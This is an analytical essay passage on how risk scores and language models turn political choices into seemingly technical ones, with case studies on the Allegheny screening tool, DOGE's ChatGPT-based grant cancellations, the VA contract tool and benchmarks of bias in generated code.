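The differences between models are harder to dismiss, because all four got the same prompt. For Spain, Claude allocated 25.6% to pensions and GPT-4o allocated 7.9%, a gap of about $69 billion. The study's significance tests are doubtful, because one reported statistic is far larger than six runs per model could produce, and the tests apparently treated related spending lines as separate observations. But Claude's six answers for Spanish pensions all fell between about 24% and 26%, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Other answers varied much more between runs, with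 DeepSeek's share for Spanish health ranging from 7% to 24%.

Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, estimated the weights more directly. He told GPT-4o mini that it was a minister or central bank governor, described a policy such as a fiscal stimulus or a tax reform, and gave a forecast of seven outcomes, each at a higher or lower level. The model had to rate its support from 0 to 100 without explaining its rating. He ran each of the 640 scenarios 100 times.

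| Outcome at the higher level | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | −15.9 |
| Environmental harm | −14.5 |
| Inequality | −14.3 |
| Risk to financial stability | −12.7 |
| Public debt | −9.0 |
| Inflation | −7.1 |
| Economic growth | +2.9 |

Chupilkin then ran the stimulus scenarios on four more models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Unemployment influenced every model's responses the most and growth had little effect, a pattern he describes as a left-of-centre orientation.

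The table doesn't quite support that label, because the size of each effect depends on the size of the change he described. Higher growth meant 2 percentage points above the forecast instead of half a point, so growth beat the forecast in both cases. Higher inequality meant that the Gini coefficient rose by 2 points instead of falling by 2. If the forecasts had ranged from a recession to a boom, growth might have mattered far more. Conservatives also dislike unemployment and bank failures. The experiment does show that models, at least ones that are now a few generations old, had consistent priorities without being given any.

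Those priorities also changed with the question and the model. Higher inflation counted against a policy by about 13 points when GPT-4o mini was in the role of a central bank governor, but by only five or six points in the other roles. Higher unemployment counted against a stimulus by 12 points with one of the Claude models and 42 with another. A council with a written formula can look up w and vote to change it. If it relied on a language model's judgement instead, it would have to run an experiment like Chupilkin's to estimate the weights, and repeat it whenever the supplier replaced the model.

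## Default actions and combined scores: the Allegheny child-welfare tool

Weights and targets produce a score, but somebody must also decide who sees it, in what form, and what happens if nobody objects. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has published an unusual amount about how it made these choices for the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Since August 2016, the county's child-welfare hotline staff have used the tool to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate.

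### From a phone call to a default

When a caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, state law requires an investigation and the tool isn't used. For other reports, the county can choose whether to investigate, so a screener collects the details and runs the tool. For each child in the report, the tool uses county records on the family to estimate the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.

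The tool then converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers about 5% of the children in the developers' test records, so a child with a 20 is in the top 5% for risk. Even so, judges remove fewer than half of the children who score 20.

Next, the tool uses the highest score of any child in the report as the household's score. According to a paper by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the county then applies two rules, which it calls protocols. If the highest score is at least 18 and any child is under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk" label instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. If every child scores 12 or less and is at least seven years old, the label is "low-risk" and the software preselects closing the report. A supervisor can override either default. All other reports get a number and no default.

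Like any threshold, the cut-offs of 18 and 12 reflect a judgment about how serious each kind of mistake is. But their effect depends on how the tool combines the children's scores and how hard it is to override the default.

### A family with scores of 5, 10 and 18

*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, gives the example of a call about a five-year-old whose score is 5. The child has siblings aged 10 and 15, who score 10 and 18. The county could show the screener any of the following:

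| What the screener sees | This family | What the software preselects |
|---|---|---|
| Every child's score | 5, 10 and 18 | Nothing |
| The alleged victim's score | 5 | Nothing |
| The highest score | 18 | Nothing |
| A household label, as the county does | High-risk | An investigation |

The predictions are the same in every row, so making them more accurate wouldn't tell the county which row to choose.

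There is a good argument for looking at all the children in a report. County staff had to assess every child long before the tool existed. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) reports that frontline workers considered it "somewhat arbitrary" which child the records named as the victim. If the 15-year-old is in danger, the county shouldn't overlook her because the neighbour mentioned only her little brother. But nobody has reported anything about the 15-year-old, and her parents may face an investigation because of old records about her. People who agree on all three scores can disagree about whether that is fair.

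Taking the highest score also makes larger families look riskier. About 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, 28% of families with two children and 39% of families with three would have at least one child in that range. The chance that every child scores 12 or less would fall from 60% with one child to 22% with three. Siblings share parents and many of the same records, so the real effect is smaller. But in the developers' tests of the first version, 24% of reports were in the top group, then labeled "mandatory screen-in".

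The county could keep using the highest score but rank households against other households instead of against individual children. Only about 15% of households would then score 18 or more, and the software would preselect fewer investigations.

### What the audit found

The auditors obtained roughly the same records the developers had used to build the second version of the tool, covering reports from 2010 to 2014 with about 800 variables. The county also gave them the weights of several versions and three months of data from the tool's use in early 2021. The auditors recalculated scores using different ways of combining them and retrained the model without certain kinds of records.

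When each child had a separate score, Black and non-Black families were about equally likely to get any given score except 1 and 20. The county's household labels would have marked 33% of Black households as high-risk, compared with 20% of non-Black households. Black households also scored higher on average than non-Black households with the same number of children, so household size doesn't explain the gap.

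Combining scores also affects how well the tool appears to perform. The developers mostly reported its accuracy for individual children, although screeners see one result per household. The ACLU evaluated the tool using six combinations of scores and outcomes. The tool often did best on the developers' measure, and sometimes had more false positives and larger racial gaps on measures closer to how the county uses it.

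Some of the variables added very little to the model's accuracy. A record of juvenile probation in the household can raise a family's score, and 27% of Black households in the data had such a record, compared with 9% of other households. When the auditors retrained the model without the probation data, its area under the curve fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, while the share of families with a probation history whom it classified as high-risk fell by more than 10%. Because the probation data added so little accuracy, the county could have decided on other grounds whether a teenager's probation should count against the household.

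To choose variables for the first version, the developers started with more than 800 and dropped those with a t-ratio below 1.6. (The t-ratio compares the size of an estimated effect with its uncertainty.) They then re-estimated the model on 50 random samples and kept the 112 variables with t-ratios above 2.2. In a footnote that the audit also highlights, they called the 2.2 cut-off "rather arbitrary", though they had tried higher and lower ones. Elsewhere in their account, they used the same words about the 1.6 cut-off. The ACLU points out that such a cut-off could determine whether a parent's mental health diagnosis affects the family's chance of an investigation. But the audit doesn't show that a different cut-off would have changed which families the county investigated.

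The auditors analysed an updated second version of the tool, in use in July 2021, rather than that first version. The second version selected its variables by a different method. By the time the auditors published, the county had adopted a third version. They believed that several of the same design choices still shaped it, but they didn't have the data to test this. The figures of 33% and 20% show how the tool would have labelled old reports, not whom supervisors chose to investigate. The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published.

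### The county's case

The county did much of what critics ask of public agencies. It owns the tool's code, which made it easier to share the model with outsiders. It met with families involved with the child-welfare system more than a year before the launch, and it commissioned independent evaluations and an ethical review.

The review, by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, appears in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). They argued that the county should compare the tool with its staff's existing decisions, which also contained errors and racial disparities. On that comparison they approved of the tool, and they thought it would itself be an ethical problem not to use the most accurate method available. They were also less troubled by a high score here than in policing, because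 it leads to a closer look at the family and possibly to help.

The comparison favours the tool in some respects. Before it existed, staff closed about a quarter of the reports that it would have put in the top group. The developers also checked the scores against hospital records, in case the model was predicting what the agency would do rather than what would happen to children. They found that 3.14% of children whose highest score was 20 had been to hospital after a physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those who never scored above 1.

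Dare and Gambrill wanted protocols for using information about people who were not the main focus of the call. The county replied that this concern was not relevant because screeners could already look up the same records. That reasonably answers a privacy objection, but it doesn't settle how the tool should combine the scores. Letting a screener read about an older sister is different from letting the sister's score determine the default for the whole household.

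The county's leaders made some of these choices deliberately. Their highest priority was cases in which a child had died or nearly died, so the developers set the first cut-off for mandatory investigations to capture as many of those cases as possible. The group above the cut-off contained 49% of them. Setting such a priority is a proper job for public officials, and voters can hold them to it more easily than they can dispute a t-ratio.

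### What an override costs

In its 2017 response to the review, the county wrote that the score "should never override the workers' clinical judgment". Yet screeners could not close a report in the mandatory group. A supervisor had to close it and document the reasons, and the county reviewed every override.

Suppose the software preselects an investigation for 100 families. Without a default, a supervisor would investigate 70 of them and close the other 30 reports, but in 10 cases on each side her preference is too slight for her to write the justification an override requires. With investigation as the default, she overrides 20 cases and the county investigates 80 families. If the software preselected closing the reports instead, she would override it 60 times and the county would investigate 60 families, 20 fewer, even though her opinions about them were the same.

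The size of that difference depends on how hard it is to override the default. If an override took one click, she might follow her own view in all 100 cases, but if it required a meeting with the director, she might override the default only when she thought it was badly wrong. The override procedure is therefore also a parameter that affects how many families the county investigates.

Override rates in Allegheny fit this account but don't prove it. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the first version's use from 2016 to 2018. Supervisors closed the reports of 21% of the children in the mandatory group and left the default in place for the other 79%. But the developers' older data show that staff investigated 75% of the reports in that group even before there was a default, so supervisors may simply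 have agreed with it most of the time. The 79% also counts children while the 75% counts reports, so the small difference between them doesn't show how many decisions the default changed.

Interviews give more direct evidence that the effort of disagreeing with the tool affects screeners' decisions. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges in its summary of the research that some screeners told researchers they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work. The same summary describes a technical fault that displayed some wrong scores in the tool's first year. Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, better than the wrong ones on their screens, so they evidently also relied on other information about the families.

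A score without a default may have even less influence. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. If an agency wants its staff to follow a tool, a default would probably be more effective than a more prominent number.

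### Overrides and race

Cheng and colleagues also compared the staff's decisions with those the tool alone would have produced, assuming an investigation of every child who scored 15 or more.

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Staff using the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

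By departing from the tool, staff more than halved the racial gap it would have produced alone. In interviews, they described weighing the whole situation and adjusting for what they saw as the tool's limitations. However, the county has never let the tool decide alone, and the researchers chose the cut-off of 15. Among the cut-offs they tried from 10 upwards, 15 produced the second-largest gap, though staff had a smaller gap than the tool at every one of these cut-offs.

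The county can cite other research in which the tool itself narrowed racial gaps. One study, using reports unaffected by the tool as a comparison, estimated that the tool cut the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk reports from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Two of its three authors had helped to develop the tool. But in a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, the gap in investigations also fell, by half.

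These results are compatible with the ACLU's. A default treats Black and white families with the same score alike, so it can reduce a gap that arises when screeners treat them differently. But it can't stop Black households from getting high scores more often, which is what the 33% and 20% figures measure. People who want families with the same record treated the same will see an improvement, but those who think the records themselves reflect unequal policing and poverty will still object.

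As of October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use. It says staff consider the score alongside their own experience, but doesn't mention the defaults. It also describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", whereas the model in the county's 2024 paper predicted removal by a judge. Unless the target has changed since then, this wording hides the choice to use removal as a proxy for harm.

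## Gaps in instructions that language models fill

Allegheny County wrote its rules down, so critics could find the cut-off of 18 and argue about it. When an official asks a language model to sort cases, there may be no written rule. The official gives an underspecified instruction, meaning one that several materially different outputs would satisfy, and the model supplies the missing definition or rule. The official gets a plain answer or a working program, often with no sign that anything was missing.

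Suppose the council asks a model for a program that picks out "families in hardship" for a one-off grant. The model has to decide what a family is and what hardship is. These are three reasonable pairs of definitions, applied to three households:

| Household | Monthly income | Left after rent | Children, and income below €1,500 | Children, and under €1,000 after rent | Anyone with income below €1,500 |
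|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent with one child | €1,400 | €900 | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| Couple with three children | €2,400 | €800 | Nothing | Grant | Nothing |
| Couple without children | €1,300 | €900 | Nothing | Nothing | Grant |

All three programs would run without errors and do what the council asked. A councillor who knew to look could at least find the definition in a line of code. If the council instead asked the model about each household separately, the definition might not be written anywhere, and it could change from one household to the next.

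### One question about 1,162 grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is an American agency that funds historical research, archives, books and museums. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal judge's ruling on the cancellations, describes how officials chose which grants to cancel.

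In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one high, medium, low or "not applicable". Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two men in their twenties, arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up to cut spending. They had never worked in government or handled grants, and they wanted to cancel more grants.

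For each grant that staff had marked "not applicable", Fox gave ChatGPT a short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in fewer than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No". He submitted 1,162 descriptions, according to a list of court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies, which sued over the cuts.

Fox didn't define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The words "at all" in the prompt meant that even a slight connection to DEI was enough. The prompt also asked for a yes or no instead of the grades that NEH staff had used, so a weak connection counted as much as a strong one. The model received only a brief description, because neither man had read the applications.

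ChatGPT answered "Yes" for 1,057 of the grants, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*, an article for Fortune. That is 91% of a set in which the agency's own staff, working from the same presidential orders, had seen nothing relevant. These are some of the reasons it gave:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for "Yes" |
|---|---|
| New heating and cooling for a museum in North Carolina | Better preservation gives diverse audiences more access |
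| Scanning old medical books with paper flaps | It promotes inclusivity in digitization |
| An anthology of fiction by Soviet Jewish writers | It explores how Jewish writers dealt with the Holocaust |
| A history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes | The industry influenced officials, which affected waste management |
| Scanning African-American newspapers from California | It preserves underrepresented voices |

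ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent even across similar grants. Rogelberg counts 11 grants for heating and cooling equipment, and ChatGPT flagged two of them. It flagged one of the two for addressing environmental sustainability, which Fox's question hadn't mentioned.

Before he used ChatGPT, Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot". The method was crude, but his list of words became a court exhibit, so anyone can read it and object that "equality" shouldn't be on it. Critics of ChatGPT's definition of DEI have no such list and can only guess at the definition from a thousand one-line answers.

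### The aim and the boundary

Trump's order to end DEI grants set a political aim in public, and people who disliked it could protest, vote against his party or sue. But that aim did not settle which grants to end. It could cover grants for diversity training, for scholarship that argues for a more inclusive society, for any research on women or minorities, or for anything that might widen a museum's audience. A supporter of the order could choose any of these interpretations. Fox's prompt left the choice to ChatGPT, which applied one at least as broad as the last.

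Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, accepted the review and said its objective was to start with "a clean slate". But he disagreed about what counted as DEI. When he was shown ChatGPT's reasons under oath, he said that neither the flap books nor the African-American newspapers involved DEI. At the time, nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote those reasons. He emailed Fox on 1 April to say that grants should continue if the stated reason showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected this and sent out the termination notices under McDonald's name.

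It is hard to say how many grants a narrower definition would have saved. Rogelberg reports that only 42 of the grants put to ChatGPT survived. If so, at least 64 of the roughly 106 grants for which it answered "No" lost their money anyway. McDonald wrote in the email that DOGE also wanted cuts to reduce the deficit. The officials may have been determined to cancel nearly everything, in which case the model mostly supplied reasons to write in a spreadsheet. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had worked out what Fox wanted and supplied it, which is possible, though it did let nine grants for heating systems through.

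Grant holders could not have learned any of this from their letters. The version McMahon reproduces cited the agency's priorities and the president's agenda but did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed use of AI. It produced about 3,700 more after the court ordered it to.

The government argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. Judge McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", according to WTOP News's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). She also compared the argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. In May 2026 she ruled that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection,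 and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She told the government to withdraw the termination letters, but did not order it to pay the money immediately. When she ruled, it was unclear whether the government would appeal.

McMahon held that the government may not withdraw these grants because of the views they express, so the aim of the cancellations was itself unlawful, and a careful definition of DEI would not have changed that. Her answer about responsibility applies more widely, to officials who leave a definition to a model. They still have to answer for the definition, even if they can't say what it was.

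### "Munchable" contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for American military veterans. In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE with no background in health care or government, started on 17 March. By his second day he had written, with AI's help, a tool to sort the contracts. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the tool's code and the list of contracts the tool had flagged.

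The tool used a language model to judge whether each contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. He wanted to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but ProPublica's analysis of the prompts shows that he did not define "core medical/benefits", "necessary consultant" or DEI. The model also had to judge whether prices were reasonable without any normal prices for comparison. It received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words, because Lavingia had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for.

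Some of the results were factual errors, not value choices. The model listed about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct figures were in public databases, and Lavingia says VA staff later corrected the errors.

Other results depended on what the model counted as patient care. It flagged internet service because it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". That is true, but a hospital can't do much without the internet, and no political party wants hospitals to lose it. The model also flagged a contract for checking medical records and billing as mere administrative support, even though its output described the checks as essential to the accuracy of both.

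The most political gap concerned work that the VA could do with its own staff. This reason appeared in the model's output in about a third of cases, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts because the prompt listed their tasks as easy to bring in-house. Left and right have long disagreed about how much a government should do itself rather than buy from companies. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies government use of AI, told ProPublica that some of these services are cheaper to buy. The VA was also under a hiring freeze and planned to cut around 80,000 employees, so it's unclear who would have done the work.

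One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model entered "not found" in every field, then classed the contract as "munchable" because there was no evidence that it involved essential care. Contracts with missing information were munchable by default, which is important when the model reads only the first few pages. If missing information had counted in favour of keeping a contract, the same documents would have produced a shorter list of munchable contracts.

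Lavingia thought that one part of the prompt was probably added after a colleague complained that an earlier version wasn't "aggressive enough". ProPublica found that the clarifications made in response to past errors all addressed contracts the tool had failed to flag, rather than contracts it had flagged by mistake. Such changes have much the same effect as lowering a threshold, but they are harder to notice because no number changes.

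Lavingia admits the tool made mistakes. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He knew others would vet his list, and he says no contract ended "without human review". The VA says its contracting experts and senior staff review each decision several times.

The numbers partly support this defence. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the VA said it had ended nearly 600 in total, so most of those flagged were still running when ProPublica published in June 2025. Reviewers may have chosen to keep them or may not have reached them yet. At least two dozen flagged contracts had ended, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research, but no public record shows whether the tool was the reason. Many people inside the VA told reporters they couldn't see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round of cuts,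 before Lavingia arrived, staff had to justify a contract in 255 characters, and one recalled having only a few hours.

This kind of review is better for catching errors than for questioning definitions. Lavingia listed the contracts flagged as "munchable" first, so an employee who starts at the top can spot the ceiling lifts and save them. To find the contracts that a different definition of patient care would have flagged, she would have to read the tens of thousands further down the list.

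Unlike Fox, Lavingia published his prompt, and several contractors wrote to ask him how to keep their contracts. The published prompt let experts see where its instructions had gaps, but ProPublica still had to go through the model's justifications to see how it had filled them.

### What models write when the rule is left open

Neither review shows what the same model would have done with a different instruction. Experiments on generated code can test that.

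*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) presents SocialBias-Bench, a set of 343 programming tasks. In 51 of them, the program decides who can get a social benefit. Others cover university admissions, licences, health programmes and jobs. Each task gives the model a list of facts about a person and an empty function with a neutral description, such as selecting people who would suit journalism. The model has to choose which of those facts the function will use.

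The researchers then ran each program on invented people who were identical except for one sensitive characteristic, such as gender. They counted a program as biased if it treated these people differently. They tested four models, each of which wrote five programs per task. The table gives the share of working programs that were biased.

| Model | Any characteristic | Race | Gender | Age | Employment status |
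|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.6% | 19.4% | 20.9% | 31.3% | 33.2% |
| Codechat-bison | 40.1% | 10.4% | 14.7% | 21.8% | 10.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.3% | 4.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% | 22.7% |
| Code Llama 70B | 28.3% | 7.8% | 10.9% | 10.5% | 17.5% |

These models are several generations old, and the prompts included race, religion and other sensitive characteristics in the list of facts, along with their possible values. The rates therefore measure how often a model uses such a fact when given it, not how often it would ask for one. Benefit offices hold their claimants' ages and often much else, so the set-up is plausible.

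"Biased" is also a strong word for some of these programs. The benchmark lists employee status among the facts relevant to social benefits, and age among those relevant to licences. A program that gives unemployment benefit only to the unemployed is working as it should. Race is a clearer case of bias, and the favoured groups differed by model. When the programs favoured a race, GPT-3.5's tended to favour Black people, codechat-bison's white people, Code Llama's Asian people, and Claude 3 Haiku's Hispanic and Asian people. An agency that changed supplier could therefore change whom its program favoured, even if it kept the same instructions.

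A second experiment compares simple rules with machine learning. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models tasks such as predicting who will repay a loan, reoffend or pass the bar exam. The prompt said the models could use any of the listed facts, which included sensitive ones such as race, sex and age, and three useless ones such as favourite colour. The models were asked to write a program made of "if" statements in half of the comparison and code that trains a predictive model in the other half.

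On average, sensitive characteristics appeared in about 59% of the simple programs and 88% of the machine-learning ones. The models were selective about what they included. Llama 3.3 70B used 89% of the sensitive characteristics in its machine-learning code but only 11% of the useless facts.

A councillor with no technical training could probably spot a line of code that refuses a loan if the applicant is a woman. Discrimination is harder to spot in the machine-learning version, where "sex" is one word in a list of inputs and nobody knows what the program will do with it until it has learned from the data.

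Bui and colleagues treat every such use as a risk of discrimination, on the principle that a fair program shouldn't use these characteristics. That principle is disputed. Amsterdam's model followed it and still flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, while the British liver score uses age openly. So the 88% doesn't measure how many people the programs would harm, but it does show that models usually make the same disputed choice by using these characteristics. None of the programs in a sample the researchers checked by hand did anything to make that use fairer.

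### Ten identical answers

The council might look for gaps by making the same request ten times and comparing the programs. Differences between them mean the instruction was ambiguous, but matching programs don't rule out ambiguity, because the model may default to one reading.

Bui and colleagues set their models to always pick the most probable next piece of text, so a model should return the same program every time it gets the same prompt, even if the prompt is ambiguous. Rewording the prompt may not reveal the ambiguity either. The researchers phrased each task in 50 different ways, and CodeGemma 7B's machine-learning programs still used the sensitive characteristics 98.6% of the time. If each new wording had that chance independently, ten out of ten programs would use a given characteristic in 87% of trials. A council that saw ten matching programs might think it had given a clear instruction,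 even though the match came from CodeGemma's default choice.

Comparing different companies' models would sometimes work better. It would have exposed the choice of which race to favour, but it would often have missed the choice to use sensitive characteristics at all, since even Gemma 3 27B, the model that used them least in the machine-learning test, did so 71% of the time.

Another parameter is the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. When Rabbi and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.2, the share of biased programs rose from 28.5% to 65.2% for Code Llama but fell from 40.1% to 19.4% for codechat-bison. Engineers have a good technical reason to lower the temperature, since it makes results easier to reproduce, but doing so can also change how much a model's programs use sensitive characteristics.

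### Writing the rule down first

Telling a model to be fair can make the programs it writes more biased. Rabbi and colleagues added two sentences to the prompt that asked the model to think step by step and consider the condition carefully "to ensure fairness". The share of biased programs rose from 60.6% to 72.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 40.1% to 55.5% for codechat-bison. It barely changed for Claude 3 Haiku and fell slightly for Code Llama. They think that reasoning step by step brings out stereotypes the models learned in training. Another possible explanation is that the prompt didn't define "fairness". A model that took it to mean helping disadvantaged groups would write programs that favour them, and the test would count those as biased.

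In one experiment, programs were less often biased when the instructions were more specific. Several copies of GPT-3.5 acted as a software team, and in some teams one copy wrote out the requirements before another wrote the code. Among teams without a tester, 20.8% of programs were biased with written requirements and 37.0% without them. The exact gap is uncertain because each team attempted each task only once and fewer programs worked without written requirements.

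The researchers then had a model sort every available fact into "required" or "restricted" before any coding began. Tools that make a model list its assumptions apply a similar idea more broadly. They report that this list helped bring the biased share of GPT-3.5's code down to 48.4%. Other copies of the model then checked the code against the list and rewrote it, and after three rounds the share was 16.9%. Writing the rule down evidently helped much more once the code was checked against it. But specific instructions have limits. When Bui and colleagues told models to avoid sensitive characteristics, the machine-learning programs still used them more often than the simple ones did.

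In this system, a model wrote the list of which facts the program could use, under a rule that excluded any fact the task didn't explicitly require. That is a sensible default for race. But if the council asked for a winter fuel grant for pensioners and forgot to mention age in its description, the program would have to ignore age. The council could read the list, though, and see the mistake before anyone lost a payment.

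Employment status was the only characteristic that the checks hardly affected. It still influenced 16.6% of programs after three rounds, because the checking model tended to accept it when the code also dealt with income. Rabbi and colleagues count this as a failure. Accepting it would be a mistake in a program that awards university places, but correct in a program for people who have just lost their jobs. The model can't determine which facts a benefit should depend on unless the council has decided.

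## How political choices come to look technical

Officials were settling political questions with formulas long before ChatGPT. Since the 1960s, philosophers, historians and political scientists have tried to explain how this happens and why the public rarely objects, mostly by studying economists, engineers and aid workers. They describe several processes, and the remedy depends on which one is at work, because a council can take a decision back from an expert only if it knows that a decision was made.

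### Experts, politicians and the aim

In *The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described three ways for experts and politicians to divide their work. Sager's *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance* (2007) dates the essay to 1963. In one of the three, the decisionistic model, politicians choose the aims and experts find the means. This view treats values as preferences, so nobody can reason a politician out of her aims, and voters can only approve or reject what she did to pursue them. In another, the technocratic model, experts claim authority from their technical knowledge. They work out what the economy or national security requires, and politicians carry it out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he worried that whoever defines "growth" or "security"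 then decides what kind the country needs, without any debate.

Habermas preferred a pragmatic model, in which experts and politicians question each other, the public takes part, and the aims can change along with the techniques. Richard Jeffrey's advice that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide is closer to the decisionistic model. That model leaves out the councillors' need to learn from an engineer what a target would involve before they can decide whether they want it. Suppose they ask for a tool that catches 80% of errors. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, visiting the 2,000 riskiest households catches 65%. To reach 80%, inspectors would have to visit another 3,400 households, 3,230 of which filed correct claims. Many councillors would drop the target when they learned this.

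Sager tested the three models on Swiss cantons, which run their own alcohol prevention policies. Cantons where administrators dominated had the broadest and most adequate policies, while cantons where either scientists or politicians had a lot of influence delivered more. Overall, strong administrators with close ties to scientists did best. This is evidence for expert administration, but the study measured the design and delivery of programmes, and a voter who thinks the state should not discourage drinking would not count more programmes as a success.

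According to Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, the philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg criticises Habermas for implicitly depoliticizing technology. Habermas worried about technical thinking spreading into politics, and paid less attention to the political choices built into particular machines. Oraldi thinks Habermas's theory can be repaired, but the objection matters for screening tools because Amsterdam's politicians and experts could have discussed welfare well without ever mentioning the 0.56.

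### Moving a decision one step away

Depoliticization means moving a decision out of open political dispute, or making it appear not to be political. *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* (Wamsley, 2024) notes that the usual definition comes from the political scientist Peter Burnham. In *New Labour and the Politics of Depoliticisation* (2001), Burnham described a style of governing that consists of "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making". He thought that politicians keep their power when they govern this way, often by controlling decisions indirectly, and that the distance protects them when the results are unpopular.

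Flinders and Buller (2006), in *Depoliticisation: Principles, Tactics and Tools*, divide depoliticisation into three tactics. Politicians using an institutional tactic hand a decision to a separate body, such as a central bank. With a rule-based tactic, they bind themselves to a rule, as Britain did in 1990 when it joined a European system that fixed the pound's value within a narrow range and left ministers little choice about interest rates. With a preference-shaping tactic, they persuade people that there is nothing to decide, for example by claiming that globalisation leaves no alternative. Flinders and Buller point out that the decision remains political in all three cases, so "arena-shifting" would be a more accurate name than depoliticisation.

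An agency that buys software can use all three tactics. It can leave the threshold to its data team, program a default that staff must justify overriding, or claim that its decisions simply follow from the data. Hatipoğlu thinks welfare algorithms relocate politics without removing it, which matches Flinders and Buller's conclusion. He adds that human review may come too late if the categories and the burden of proof are already built into the software. Filgueiras, in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, similarly argues that police officers who get recommendations from a predictive system still choose, but from options that somebody else's model has framed.

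Making political choices look technical doesn't always protect politicians from blame. In September 1992, currency traders forced the pound out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, and voters blamed the British government anyway.

### Why officials reach for numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials adopt strict numerical rules more often because they are under pressure from outsiders who distrust their judgement than because numbers work better. He wrote that quantification is "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide".

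His main case is the United States Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. A 1936 law allowed federal flood projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs. Railways and electricity companies that stood to lose business attacked the Corps' figures, as did rival agencies that wanted to build the dams themselves. The Corps responded by making its cost-benefit analysis more uniform and detailed, with rules for pricing things like recreation. French state engineers, who came from elite schools and had great prestige, also did economic calculations, but they could treat the results as an aid to judgement because fewer people could challenge them.

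If Porter is right, agencies under suspicion should find risk scores especially attractive. In *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, O'Sullivan (2026) reports that the Dutch government presented its system for detecting childcare benefit fraud as a way to replace officials' discretion with objective scoring. In the scandal that followed, tens of thousands of families were falsely accused, and O'Sullivan reports that the system penalised dual nationality and low income. He describes such tools as a way to "launder political decisions through technical processes".

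But Porter's history also gives a reason to use numbers. A rule that binds officials stops them from doing favours for friends, and the railways could attack the Corps' estimates only because the Corps had written them down.

### A farming project in a country of miners

The anthropologist James Ferguson studied a more thorough kind of depoliticization, in which the description of a problem leaves out its political causes. *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990) follows a rural development project that the World Bank and Canada funded in the mountains of Lesotho from 1975 to 1984. The World Bank's planners described Lesotho as a country of traditional peasants barely touched by the modern economy, so they proposed roads and better seeds and livestock. But men from Lesotho had been working in South African mines for generations. Ferguson cites research from the 1970s in which wages from South Africa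 made up about 70% of rural household income and crops about 6%.

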